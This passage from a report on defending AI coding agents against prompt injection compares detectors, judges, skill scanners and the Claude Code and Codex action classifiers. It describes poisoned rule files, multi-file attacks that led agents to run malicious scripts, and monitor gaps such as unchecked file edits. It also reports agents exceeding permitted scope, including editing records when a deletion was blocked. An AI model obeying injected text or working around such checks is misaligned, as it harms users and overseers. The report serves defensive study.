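| Prompt Guard 2 (smaller) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 60.9% | 60.8% | 31.7% |
| Prismor | 6.5% | 17.5% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 69.1% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 59.8% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
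| Qwen2.5-7B as judge | not given | not given | 57.4% | 54.3% | 14.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B as judge | not given | not given | 55.3% | 78.3% | 8.3% |

The best results are encouraging. Horizon-Labs and Wolf Defender, both from 2026, caught more than 70 percent of the attacks in each simulated environment with almost no false alarms. Prompt Guard 2 raised nearly as few false alarms and caught between 58 and 69 percent. ProtectAI v2 and PIGuard would have stopped most AgentDojo tasks even when there was no attack. PIGuard gave its maximum score of 1.00 to a message confirming a password update.

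The detectors' rankings changed a lot from test to test. PIGuard came first on BIPIA and close to last on AgentDojo, probably because its training data included 1,116 complete BIPIA examples. It had also seen 53 of the 62 attack instructions that Liu planted in τ-bench, but only as short prompts, and this did not help when the surrounding text was different. It caught 52 percent of the results containing those instructions and 56 percent of those containing the other nine. Horizon-Labs's training data shared no known examples with any of the tests, but it did include documents and tool results with planted instructions.

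A team choosing a detector for a coding agent should therefore be wary of these detection rates, since neither simulated environment involves programming. False-alarm rates were more consistent between the two environments, and a team can measure them by running a detector on the results of its agent's ordinary work. Formatting can also cause false alarms. PIGuard flagged 24.6 percent of harmless passages from GitHub README files, but only 5.6 percent after Liu stripped the tables, badges and links. Liu left two other detectors out of the study because they flagged every README passage.

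The detection rates also probably overstate how well the detectors would work in practice. Liu set the 1 percent threshold using the same harmless texts as in the test, which a real deployment could not do. Liu also used only fixed attacks, and an attacker who adapts to the detector would get more past it. The study does not cover commercial detectors.

### Judges and marked text

A language model can also act as a judge. Liu gave each judge the user's request and one tool result, and asked whether the result was meant to make the assistant do something the user had not requested. The score was the probability of "yes" relative to "no". Even without training for this task, the judges caught between 54 and 78 percent of the attacks in the simulated environments.

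Knowing the user's request should help, because "delete the old configuration" is suspicious in a bug report about fonts but normal in a migration guide. The disadvantage is the extra computation, since every tool result has to pass through a model with 7 or 8 billion parameters, compared with about 0.3 billion for Horizon-Labs.

The judges also missed different attacks than the detectors did. The Qwen judge caught 69 percent of BIPIA's first group of code attacks and 61 percent of the second, while a detector called Sheltron caught only 16 percent of the second. But Sheltron caught 87 percent of the attacks that changed how the assistant answered the user's own question, and the Qwen judge caught 1 percent. The prompt's wording may partly explain the judge's low rate, since Liu asked it about actions and did not try other wordings.

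Some published results for judges are much better. Maloyan and Namiot report claimed rates below 1 percent for both false alarms and missed attacks for PromptArmor, another system that uses a language model to find injections. They caution that little testing has been done against adaptive attacks. A judge is also a language model that has to read the hostile text, so an attacker could inject it too.

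Another method is to leave the text in place and mark it as untrusted. Microsoft's version, called spotlighting, comes in three forms:

- Delimiters: the harness puts a marker before and after the untrusted text.
- Datamarking: it inserts a special character throughout the text, for example in place of every space.
- Encoding: it rewrites the text in a code that the model can decode.

In each case, the harness tells the model to treat text marked this way as material to work on and not to follow instructions in it. Spotlighting produces no flag, so it has no detection or false-alarm rate. It works only if the model follows this direction, so it depends on the model more than other kinds of scanning do.

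Ye and colleagues found that models rely more on style than on role tags. This suggests that marks throughout a text might work better than delimiters around it, though their experiments on role tags do not establish this. Spotlighting is easier to use on issues and web pages than on code, because an agent has to reproduce lines of code exactly to edit them, and characters inserted for datamarking could end up in the edited file.

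### Scanners for skills, MCP servers and instruction files

A skill is an installable package of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that teaches an agent a task. A skill scanner reads the instructions and scripts before the agent loads them. A scanner for MCP servers can check each server's tool descriptions. The model reads these descriptions to choose a tool, and Maloyan and Namiot describe "tool poisoning" attacks that put instructions in them.

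A scanner typically produces a report with a verdict and reasons. *claude-plugins-reference-2026* (2026), by the security company Snyk, rates the skill of that name a medium risk, with the verdict "Warn". The skill explains how Claude's plugins work, and one reason for the verdict is that it describes how to install plugins from public sources, whose content could then influence the agent. Gen Agent Trust Hub's *claude-code-plugin-hacker* (2026) gives the same verdict to a skill for checking and repairing plugins, because the skill searches and deletes files in Claude's settings folder and runs commands that it finds in plugins' configuration files.

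Both reports contain useful information, but the warnings concern what the skill could do or be exposed to, and a legitimate skill can easily trigger them. For example, a plugin repair tool has to change plugin files. If many useful skills carry such warnings, developers may start to ignore them.

The number of dangerous skills depends heavily on the definition. *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) cites a Snyk study in which about 13.4 percent of skills had at least one critical issue, and a later analysis that confirmed 157 of nearly 100,000 skills as malicious, or about 0.16 percent. Snyk's critical issues included exposed secrets, which can be an honest mistake, and the later count excludes any malicious skill that the analysis could not confirm.

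Trent adds that traditional scanners often miss instructions written as prose. Red Hat (2026) describes skill text as the one part of a Claude Code plugin with no automated defence. This is too strong if it means that no tools exist, since Snyk and others scan skills. However, a risk level does not measure a scanner's detection rate, and it is unclear how often these scanners are right.

Instruction files are perhaps the hardest to scan because a legitimate one also consists of orders to the agent. In *Package Hallucination Attacks on Coding Agents through Prompt Injection in Rule Files*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested attacks that tell the agent to use the attacker's package instead of a well-known one. They used a language model to refine the hostile text while keeping it readable. The agents imported the attacker's package in an average of 79 percent of cases on a benchmark of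 individual programming tasks, and in 19 percent on a benchmark of changes to whole repositories.

The researchers then ran five detectors on the poisoned files. The detectors either missed most of the attacks or flagged many harmless files, and a language model acting as judge flagged ordinary rule files simply because they contained instructions. The hostile rule looks like an ordinary project convention about which library to use, so a scanner would need information about the package as well as the rule's wording to recognise it.

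### Where the scan runs and what follows a flag

A project can scan the same text at several points:

| When the scan runs | What it reads | Possible responses to a flag |
|---|---|---|
| A developer clones a repository | Instruction files, documentation, hidden characters | Warn the developer, or keep the file out of the prompt |
| A developer installs a skill, plugin or MCP server | Instructions, scripts, tool descriptions | Warn, or block the installation |
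| A tool returns a result | Source files, web pages, command output | Drop the result, or stop and ask a person |
| Someone opens an issue or pull request | Titles, descriptions, comments, changed instruction files | Remove hidden text, or wait for a maintainer's approval |

Scans on clone or install are infrequent, and a false alarm may take a developer only a few minutes to resolve. Scanning every tool result covers much more, including text that did not exist when the developer cloned the project, but false alarms add up. Liu counts a task as blocked if the detector flags any of its harmless results, whether the harness drops the result or asks a person. The AgentDojo tasks averaged three or four results each, so ProtectAI v2 blocked 69 percent of the tasks by flagging 30 percent of the results. Coding agents often make many more tool calls. If each harmless result has an independent 1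 percent chance of a false alarm, a session with 100 such results has a 63 percent chance of at least one false alarm.

Blocking a document can keep an agent from finishing its task, even when the detector is right. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* describes tests in which PromptGuard discarded any document it flagged, along with the information the agent needed. Under one attack on a small model, the agent using PromptGuard completed 16 percent of its users' tasks, while an agent retrained with a method called PIPETTE completed 58 percent, although PromptGuard blocked slightly more of the attacks. If a coding agent's detector discarded a bug report because of one hostile sentence, the project would be protected but the bug would go unfixed. Removing only that sentence would be better, but a detector that gives a whole passage a single score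 does not show which sentence to remove.

### Why a 1 percent false-alarm rate can be too high

Suppose a company's agents read 10,000 documents a day, one of which is hostile. A detector catches 95 percent of hostile documents but also flags 1 percent of harmless ones. On average, it will flag about 100 harmless documents and about one hostile document a day, so less than 1 percent of the documents it flags will be hostile. It will also miss a hostile document about once every 20 days.

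These numbers are hypothetical, and the false-alarm rate makes a big difference. At 0.01 percent, there would be about one false alarm a day, which a person could easily check. The smaller version of Prompt Guard 2 raised no false alarms on the 1,872 harmless results in Liu's two simulated environments, but that sample is too small to rule out a true rate of about 0.16 percent, or 16 false alarms a day at this company, even if the company's documents resemble the ones in the test. The detector also caught only about 61 percent of the attacks.

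The share of hostile documents matters just as much. If about 157 in 100,000 skills are malicious, as in the analysis Trent cites, the same hypothetical detector would find 149 of them and raise about 1,000 false alarms, or about seven for each malicious skill it finds. This is a manageable workload for a marketplace that checks each skill once. Scanning is therefore easier to justify at installation than for every document an agent reads, unless handling a flag takes little work. For example, a small detector could pass its 100 daily flags to a larger judge before a person reviews them, though the company would then also miss any attack the judge wrongly cleared.

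### What a scan misses

A scan can only check text that exists when the scan runs. In the 0DIN demonstration, the harmful command arrived from the internet after the agent had read the repository. In NVIDIA's test, the hostile AGENTS.md file did not exist until Codex built the project, so a scan of the freshly cloned repository would not have found it.

MCP servers pose a more lasting version of the same problem. Red Hat notes that a server's operator can change what the server returns without a commit, review or CI run in the project that uses it. An approved server can therefore start returning hostile text at any time, and only scanning each result would have a chance of catching it.

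An attacker can also split an attack across several files. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn* describes a demonstration by Heidy Khlaaf and Boyan Milanov of the AI Now Institute, published in July 2026. They prepared an open-source library and asked Claude Code and Codex to check it for security problems. The library's documentation presented a script as a normal part of its security checks. The script appeared to run familiar tools, but it also started a malicious compiled program. A harmless source file next to the program made it look legitimate. Both agents ran the script without asking the user.

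Each of these files looks routine by itself, so a detector that scores them one at a time would find little. A better scanner could follow the chain from the documentation to the script and the program, then compile the source file to see whether it produces the same program. But that would require investigating the whole project, which would be much slower than running a text classifier.

The most basic difficulty is that detectors work best on text that looks like an attack, while an instruction such as "run the setup script" is ordinary in most projects and harmful only if the script is. In Liu's BIPIA test, no detector or judge caught more than 39 percent of the injections that asked for an unrelated but harmless task, except PIGuard, which had been trained on BIPIA.

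### Plugin4Shell and the unchecked pin

Even a perfect scan doesn't help if the agent later installs different code. To prevent this, plugin marketplaces use pinning. A reviewer approves one version of a plugin, and the marketplace records its commit hash, a 40-character identifier for that exact snapshot of the code. The agent is then supposed to install only that snapshot.

In September 2026, the security company AIR disclosed a flaw in this process that affected Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI. According to AIR's *Plugin4Shell*, all four agents requested the pinned snapshot but did not check that they had received it. In the first three, the problem was an ambiguity in Git, the version control system that stores the code. Constantin (2026) explains in *Plugin4Shell* that Git can confuse a commit hash with a branch (a line of development) of the same name. Someone who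 controlled a plugin's repository could exploit this to supply different code, and the agent would still report that it had installed the approved version. Gemini CLI had a separate flaw with the same result.

The attacker would first need control of the repository, either by publishing a useful plugin and waiting for people to adopt it or by taking over someone else's. After that, the victim doesn't have to do anything. Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched* (2026) notes that Claude Code and Codex update plugins in the background by default. When the marketplace moves a plugin's pin to a new version, the agent fetches the code again, and the attacker's replacement can reach people who installed the plugin long before. The plugin then runs with the developer's access to files and systems.

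The fix is for the agent to compare the hash of the fetched code with the pin and stop if they differ. Constantin describes this as a one-line fix. Anthropic fixed the flaw in Claude Code 2.1.179 and OpenAI fixed it in Codex 0.146.0. Microsoft had not released a fix for Copilot when AIR published its findings, and Google said it would retire Gemini CLI instead of repairing it. ilSoftware.it's *Plugin4Shell, falla zero-click negli agenti AI* reports GitHub's response that its platform does not allow branch names that imitate commit hashes. The researchers replied that Copilot also accepts plugins from other hosts, some of which do allow them.

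AIR sells a competing marketplace and filter, and it calls Plugin4Shell the first supply chain vulnerability of the AI agent ecosystem, which is hard to reconcile with the Cline incident seven months earlier. But the fixes from Anthropic and OpenAI support its main finding. AIR also argues that a marketplace cannot fully solve the problem, because the agent fetches the code on the developer's machine. A marketplace could accept only plugins from hosts that forbid the misleading names, but this would exclude hosts that the agents officially support and would not help Gemini CLI users.

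## The case for models that resist and checks on each action

A detector has to classify an instruction such as "run the setup script" before anyone knows how the agent will respond to it. Another approach trains the model to ignore strangers' instructions and uses an action classifier to check the steps the agent then proposes. Anthropic argues most openly that these measures can make successful injections rare enough for agents to work for hours without a person approving their commands.

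Anthropic's staff have put this strongly. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Willison, 2026) reports that Cat Wu said the company had "pretty much mitigated every attack". Her colleague Thariq Shihipar later suggested "defeating the lethal trifecta" as a title for the company's announcement. ClawSouls' *The most exciting line was buried in a system card* quotes Anthropic's Boris Cherny as writing that the success rate of attacks falls to about zero when Claude Opus 5's own resistance is combined with a probe for injections and an action classifier.

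Proponents compare automatic checks with what developers actually do. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 percent of Claude Code's permission prompts, although they reject 39 percent of the plans it presents. Most prompts concern harmless commands, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. But a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off, and there the alternative to an automatic check is no check. In Anthropic's study of 1,053 paid testers, the classifier caught many more dangerous commands than people did.

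### Training a model to rank its instructions

Developers train models to respect the ranking of roles in the prompt, which gives text in a tool result no authority of its own. The model should follow an instruction in a tool result only if doing so serves the user's request. If a user asks an agent to run the tests and the README says to install a package first, the agent should normally install it. If the README also says to send the project's passwords to an outside address, the agent should ignore that instruction.

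To teach this, developers train the model on tasks in which a file or web page contains a planted command, and reward it for finishing the user's task without obeying that command. The tasks also have to include legitimate instructions in tool results, or the model would learn to ignore every README. When testers find an attack that works, the developers can add similar ones to the next round of training.

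This training depends on the harness labelling text correctly, so it cannot fix the mistake in the GitInject tests, where the harness presented outsiders' instruction files as the project's own guidance.

A team that cannot retrain a model can still add security rules to its prompt. Roshan and Nagesh (2026), in *Securing Multi-Agent Systems*, tested this on a multi-agent coding assistant. They gave every agent the same guidelines, about 500 tokens long, and compared the assistant with one that had none. On more than 150 single-message attacks, the failure rate fell from 19.48 to 2.60 percent. On 32 multi-message attacks, it fell from 75 to 46.88 percent, or from 24 successful attacks to 15.

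An attacker who plants text in a file usually can't reply to the agent, so the single-message results probably represent most indirect injections better. An agent that answers public issues is more exposed because an attacker can keep adding comments, as Guan did with Google's agent. The attacks that got past the guidelines typically presented the harmful request as part of the assistant's normal work. Roshan and Nagesh conclude that developers also need to check what an agent does as it runs.

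### Injection results in system cards

AI companies publish some test results in system cards, which describe a new model's abilities and risks. Anthropic's results have improved quickly. In the company's browser tests of its 2025 models, an automated attacker could make 100 attempts in each environment and revise its attacks as it went. The attacks succeeded 8.0 percent of the time against Opus 4.5 alone and 1.4 percent of the time against Opus 4.5 with improved safeguards.

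The success rate of attacks also depends heavily on the type of task. According to VentureBeat's report on the February 2026 card for Opus 4.6, 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment all failed, even without safeguards. When the same model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 percent of the time. Within 200 attempts, the attacker succeeded at least once in 78.6 percent of cases without safeguards and 57.1 percent with them.

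Anthropic's July 2026 card for Opus 5 reports that, in tests of agents, the model improved most over Opus 4.8 in resisting injection. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attacks succeeded across 129 browser scenarios. The card also includes a newer benchmark developed by Anthropic, the security company Gray Swan and two government institutes. TechFeed describes it as 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios that cover coding, tool use and graphical interfaces. A single attempt succeeded 0.2 percent of the time against Opus 5 and 0.5 percent against Opus 4.8. With 15 attempts, the rates were 2.0 and 5.5 percent. The rate for repeated attempts matters more for a public repository, where an outsider can open one issue after another.

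OpenAI and Google have published much less. VentureBeat's comparison of safety documents found one injection test in OpenAI's April 2026 card for GPT-5.5. The test used known attacks on connectors, which link the model to outside services, and OpenAI reported a single score. Google had published no injection results for its Gemini 3 models. The cards therefore can't show which company's models resist best.

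The independent benchmark LivePI allows a rough comparison of slightly older models. It tests a general-purpose agent on a real virtual machine with email, chat, web pages, files, code repositories and a digital wallet. Wizwand's *Indirect Prompt Injection on LivePI Total* lists attack success rates from May 2026 of 10.7 percent for Opus 4.6, 27.2 percent for GPT-5.3-Codex and 29.6 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Opus 4.6 had the lowest rate of the three, but it was still well above the zero in Anthropic's restricted coding test. A low rate in one environment is therefore weak evidence about an agent with more tools and more sources of text.

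### How Claude Code's auto mode checks an action

Anthropic launched auto mode in March 2026 and made it the default for individual and team plans that August. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), newer versions start in auto mode on every plan. A repository cannot turn on auto mode through its own settings file, so a hostile project can't use it to skip manual approval.

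Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains most of the design. Suppose Claude reads a file that tells it to send the project's access keys to an outside address for "validation". The checks then work as follows:

1. Before the file's contents reach Claude, a probe on Anthropic's servers scans them for attempts to take over the agent. If it finds one, it adds a warning to treat the text with suspicion and stick to the user's request. Claude still receives the text, so a false alarm doesn't cost it the information.
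2. If Claude proposes a tool call anyway, the harness looks at what kind it is. Tools that only read or search run at once, as do edits to files inside the project and calls that the user has allowed with a narrow rule. Auto mode sets aside broad rules, such as permission to run any Python command, because they would let almost anything through.
3. All other calls go to the action classifier. These include shell commands, web requests, calls to outside tools and changes to files elsewhere on the machine. The classifier first gives a quick yes or no, with an instruction to block if in doubt.
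4. If the quick answer is to block, the classifier considers the same input again and reasons step by step before it decides.
5. If it still blocks the call, Claude receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way without working around the block.
6. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. If nobody is there to ask, it ends the process.

The classifier applies more than 20 rules against actions such as destroying data, weakening security settings, running code from untrusted sources and skipping code review. By default it trusts only the repository that Claude is working in. It also checks whether the user authorised the particular action. "Clean up my branches" does not authorise a mass deletion, and "can we fix this?" is treated as a question rather than permission to act.

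Anthropic has since added hard denials, which are actions the classifier should never approve, even if the user authorises them. They include sending code or secrets to an outside destination. A user who wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. Organisations can also add their own hard denials. Before Claude pushes code to a repository, the classifier receives the repository's visibility (public or private), since the same push could be routine or a leak.

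Anthropic's most distinctive choice is to hide much of the session from the classifier, which receives the user's messages and Claude's tool calls but not the results of those calls or Claude's explanations of them. Hostile text in a file therefore can't reach the classifier directly, and a hijacked Claude can't use its explanations to get an action approved. In the example, the classifier never receives the file, but it can still detect that the user didn't ask for access keys to be uploaded.

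Anthropic acknowledges that this has a drawback. If Claude cancels a job that the user never named, the classifier cannot determine whether Claude looked up the job's name or made it up. The missing results also matter for installation commands. Willison imagines a package whose documentation tells the agent to run a helper program before the tests. The helper steals data, but the command looks like an ordinary part of testing, and he doubts that any version of auto mode could stop it. The 0DIN attack worked in much the same way, because Claude Code ran a harmful script without examining it.

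Anthropic measured the classifier on three sets of actions at launch:

| Actions tested | Error measured | First check alone | Both checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff | Harmless calls blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real cases in which Claude exceeded its instructions | Dangerous actions allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out | Dangerous actions allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

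The second check removes most false alarms but lets more of the dangerous actions through. Wrongly blocking one in 250 harmless calls is tolerable because Claude can usually try another way. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. Anthropic tuned the classifier mainly on cases where Claude made mistakes or took too much initiative, and only the artificial attempts resemble what an injection might cause. Anthropic also concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully reviews every action.

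### How Codex's Auto-review differs

OpenAI's equivalent starts with a sandbox. By default, Codex can read files, edit inside chosen folders and run local commands, without network access. It must ask permission for anything else. In Auto-review mode, a second Codex agent answers those requests instead of the user. OpenAI's *Auto-review* calls this "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because the sandbox keeps the same limits.

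| | Claude Code auto mode | Codex Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Actions it checks | Shell commands, web requests, outside tools, changes outside the project | Requests to cross the sandbox boundary, and other tool calls that would need approval |
| What the reviewer receives | User's messages and the agent's tool calls | User's messages, the agent's visible messages, relevant tool calls and their results |
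| When it stops the agent | 3 blocks in a row or 20 in a session | 3 blocks in a row or 10 in the last 50 reviews, within one turn |

The Codex reviewer can use tool results to check where a file name or address came from, and it can run its own read-only checks. But hostile text in those results can also influence the reviewer. Both products leave the agent's hidden reasoning out of the reviewer's input.

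*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the workload with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox. In manual mode, a user would have had to review the other 720. The automatic reviewer approved 713 and blocked seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the blocks and asked the user after the other three.

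The team also tested the reviewer on artificial injection cases. It blocked 99.3 percent of those designed to run an attacker's code, steal secrets or upload data. The rate fell to 90.2 percent when the test also included attempts to delete or tamper with data, though the researchers considered many of the additional misses too minor to block. Human and automated testers still found ways to mislead the reviewer, and Trębacz and colleagues warn against treating it as a guarantee. A hijacked agent can also do harm inside the sandbox without asking permission.

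### The Trajectory Labs evaluation

Anthropic's strongest evidence on injection comes from an evaluation it commissioned from Trajectory Labs. According to Anthropic, the testers wrote 72 scenarios that Anthropic had not seen and ran each ten times, giving 720 attempts per model and mode. An attack counted as successful if it led to an irreversible action that could harm the user, such as leaking sensitive data, financial fraud or phishing for passwords.

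The testers had optimised the attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, which was not among the models they reported on. They ran Claude Code 2.1.205 and Codex 0.144.5, the latest public versions on 17 July 2026. Both used the same simple browser tools, built by Trajectory Labs, so the test left out any protections in the companies' own browser extensions.

| Model | Mode | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
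| Claude Fable 5 | Claude Code, auto mode | 0 of 720 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Claude Code, auto mode | 0 of 720 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Claude Code, auto mode | 0 of 720 |
| Anthropic's latest models, on average | Claude Code, permission checks off | 0.09% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Codex, Auto-review | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Codex, Full Access | 19.03% |

The Claude models resisted nearly all the attacks on their own. With permission checks off, attacks succeeded 0.09 percent of the time, or about twice in 2,160 attempts if the average covers the same three models. That left auto mode almost nothing to stop, so the evaluation barely tests how well its classifier would handle an already hijacked agent. Codex's protections made a bigger difference, cutting the success rate by more than two thirds. But Full Access removes both the sandbox and the reviewer, so the figures don't show which helped more.

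The comparison between the companies needs some caution. Anthropic paid for the evaluation, chose to publish it, and notes that OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before the announcement, which could change the results. GPT-5.6 Sol did worse on browser tasks, and a developer whose agent works only with code would not face those attacks. However, the testers ran GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum reasoning effort and the Claude models only at high effort, so the effort settings did not put OpenAI's model at a disadvantage.

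Zero successes in 720 attempts also leave room for a small real risk. If the attempts were independent, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.4 percent. They were not fully independent, because each of the 72 scenarios ran ten times. Counting each scenario once, attacks could still succeed in up to about 4 percent of similar scenarios. These limits apply only to attacks like the ones in the test. Willison (2026), in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, has since reported on a researcher's attack against auto mode with a claimed success rate of 80 percent.

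### What the action classifier misses

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the classifier more directly. It inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions, so the classifier had to recognise harmful actions whether or not Claude would have resisted them. Anthropic used the first results to improve the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the repository and about which data could go where. Apollo then tested it on attacks Anthropic had never received. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, and missed about 2 percent of those the old one had caught.

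Across both sets of attacks, the miss rate fell from 12 to 7 percent. The improvement on unseen attacks suggests that Anthropic did more than patch individual examples. But roughly one in 14 harmful actions still got through, so the classifier alone would be a poor defence if the underlying model often failed to resist injections. These rates come from Anthropic. Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) gives no rates and instead describes problems that any such check has to solve. One is how much to show the reviewer, which needs context to judge an action but is more exposed to injection the more context it sees. Another is whether to step in when the agent makes a risky change or wait until the agent runs or publishes it.

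*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), the first independent study of auto mode, found a larger gap. It introduced AmPermBench, a set of 128 requests to delete old branches or stored files, cancel jobs and restart services. None of them contained an injection. The user's intention was clear, but the requests were often vague about which items the agent could touch. In one case, the user asked the agent to cancel an old job for a particular ticket, with jobs for other tickets and other people next to it.

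Claude Sonnet 4.6 carried out the requests in auto mode and attempted 253 actions that changed something. Another Claude model judged each action against a fixed list of permitted targets, and agreed with a human checker in 44 of 50 sampled cases. Auto mode allowed 115 of the 142 unsafe actions (81.0 percent), including 51 file edits that never reached the classifier. The classifier allowed 70.3 percent of the unsafe actions it checked and blocked 31.9 percent of the safe ones. The agent safely completed 32.8 percent of requests with auto mode and 29.7 percent without any permission checks.

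Ji and colleagues designed these requests to be difficult, and they warn against comparing the results with Anthropic's 17 percent miss rate. The results are also weak evidence about injected commands, because uploading access keys is much easier to recognise as unauthorised than deleting a colleague's branch instead of the user's. Anthropic has changed the classifier since the April 2026 study.

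The finding about file edits is more likely to last, because it comes from auto mode's design. Edits inside the project folder made up 36.8 percent of all actions, and auto mode allows them without running the classifier. When the agent could not find the usual command for deleting stored files, it edited the project's record of them instead. The benchmark exaggerates the damage somewhat, because it treated those records as the real system. In many projects, editing such a file would delete nothing, though in others the project's files do control live servers. According to *Shall We Approve?* (2026), edits of this kind still skipped the classifier in Claude Code 2.1.288.

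Anthropic exempts edits to project files because checking each one would slow down ordinary programming, and because developers can review the changes later. Codex likewise lets its agent edit files in permitted folders without a review. If an attacker wants to alter the code, both products therefore rely on the model to resist and on someone to notice the change. Neither would have had a reviewer check the five-minute pause in NVIDIA's test when the agent added it to the code.

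## The case for limiting what the agent can reach

An action classifier judges each command separately and will sometimes be wrong. Another approach is to assume that an attacker will eventually take control of the agent, and to limit in advance the harm a hijacked agent can do. If the agent's commands cannot open the file that holds an access key, an attacker cannot use them to read the key from that file, however persuasive the hostile text is.

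Simon Willison is the best-known advocate of limiting what an agent can reach. He notes that vendors sell guardrails that supposedly catch 95 percent of attacks, a rate he calls "very much a failing grade" in web security. He says the same of 99 percent, because an attacker can keep trying until something gets through. His collection *21 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* also points to Johann Rehberger, an independent researcher who published a report a day in August 2025 on AI tools, all of them vulnerable to well-known forms of injection. In GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026), the designers similarly expect an agent to try to read and write things it shouldn't, and to abuse the channels it is allowed to use.

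Willison made these arguments in 2025, before the latest Claude models resisted all of Trajectory Labs' attacks in auto mode. Better models make successful injections rarer, but they don't reduce what an attacker gains from one.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Willison defines the lethal trifecta as three capabilities in one agent:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any way for text or images that an attacker controls to reach the model
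- the ability to communicate externally in a way that could be used to steal data

An attacker needs all three to steal data through injection. External communication includes sending messages, loading an image from a web address, and giving the user a link to click, any of which can leak data.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on this idea and on a similar rule for the Chromium browser. It applies until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection. Until then, an agent should have at most two of these properties within a session:

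- **[A]** It can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **[B]** It can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **[C]** It can change state or communicate externally.

If a task needs all three and the agent can't start a new session with an empty context, the agent should not work autonomously. A person has to approve its actions, or the developer needs "another reliable means of validation".

The Rule of Two covers more than data theft. Suppose an agent reads public bug reports and can restart a company's servers, but can't access private data or send messages out, so it lacks two parts of the lethal trifecta. It still has all three of Meta's properties, and a malicious bug report could make it take the servers down.

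Meta allows an agent to change its permissions during a session if the change breaks the attacker's path. For example, an agent could research a problem on the web and then permanently lose its outside connection before it gains access to internal systems. Any hostile text from the web would still be in its context, but the agent could no longer send out what it found in those systems.

### Which permission a triage agent should lose

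Suppose a company has one public repository and several private ones. Whenever someone opens a public issue, an agent labels it, looks for duplicates and replies in a comment. The agent also has a token that can read the private repositories, so it can check whether engineers have already fixed a reported bug.

This agent has the complete lethal trifecta and all three of Meta's properties. A hostile issue could ask it to include private code in its reply, which is essentially what happened in GitLost. The company could remove any one of the three:

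| What the company removes | How | What it loses | What an attacker could still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to private data [B] | Use a token that covers only the public repository's issues | Replies that draw on private fixes | Cause wrong labels or misleading comments |
| Untrusted content [A] | Run the agent only on issues written by employees | Triage of the public's issues, which is most of the job | Very little, unless an employee copies in hostile text |
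| Public output [C] | Send a draft to an employee, who decides whether to post it | Immediate replies | Mislead the employee |

Willison considers outside communication the easiest part to remove in most systems. But this agent's purpose is to reply to the public, and its access to private repositories is only a convenience. The company should therefore remove the private token and have an engineer check for private fixes when it matters.

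The replacement token also has to have narrow permissions. If it could push code to the public repository, the agent would still have access to a sensitive system and break the Rule of Two. The machine running the agent usually also holds the company's key for the model provider, which Guan stole in two of his attacks. The company has to keep that key where the agent's commands cannot read it.

### How the limits work

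A file and process sandbox relies on the operating system, which runs each of the agent's commands with restricted rights. Any program the command starts inherits the same restrictions. Anthropic contrasts this with permission rules, which Claude Code checks against the text of a command before running it. The sandbox's restrictions still apply if the command does more than its name suggests. A sandbox would probably have stopped the 0DIN attack, in which an ordinary setup command fetched its payload from the internet.

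A network allow-list needs a sandbox to enforce it. In Claude Code, a sandboxed command has no direct route to the internet and must go through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that relays its traffic. The proxy refuses any destination whose name is not on the list. File and network limits also depend on each other, because a hijacked agent without network limits could send out any key it can read, and one without file limits could alter system files to regain network access.

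Credentials can be limited in scope and lifetime. A token that can only comment on issues is of little use for stealing code, and one that expires after an hour gives a thief little time to use it. A short lifetime doesn't help if the hijacked agent misuses the token immediately. For keys that an agent must be able to read, Willison recommends non-production accounts with strict spending limits.

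The harness can also let an agent use a key without reading it. Claude Code can give sandboxed commands a placeholder instead of the real key. When a command sends a request to an approved destination, the proxy replaces the placeholder with the key. An attacker who steals the placeholder doesn't get the key, although a hijacked agent can still misuse the key at the approved destination.

Another method is to separate reading from writing. One agent reads the issue but can't change anything, and a second agent can make changes but never receives the issue. The first agent must pass on only very limited output, such as a label from a fixed list, because free text could contain an attacker's instructions.

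GitHub's Agentic Workflows replace the second agent with an ordinary program. GitHub describes the default process roughly as follows:

1. The agent runs in a sandbox with no secrets, read-only GitHub tools and an allow-list for the network.
2. It can't write to the repository, so it submits a structured request, for example to add a label or open a pull request.
3. The workflow cleans the request and checks it for threats. According to GitHub's *Threat Detection*, this check looks for injection attempts, leaked secrets and malicious patches.
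4. A separate job with narrow permissions carries out the request, provided that the maintainers declared that type of write in advance.

Fixed code is good at checking structured requests. For the triage agent, it could confirm that the label exists and that the comment belongs to the issue that started the run. But it can't reliably detect whether a fluent paragraph reveals a private design. GitLost affected this same product, and the private data leaked through a public comment, which a triage workflow normally has to allow. Restricting the types of output therefore doesn't replace removing access to private repositories.

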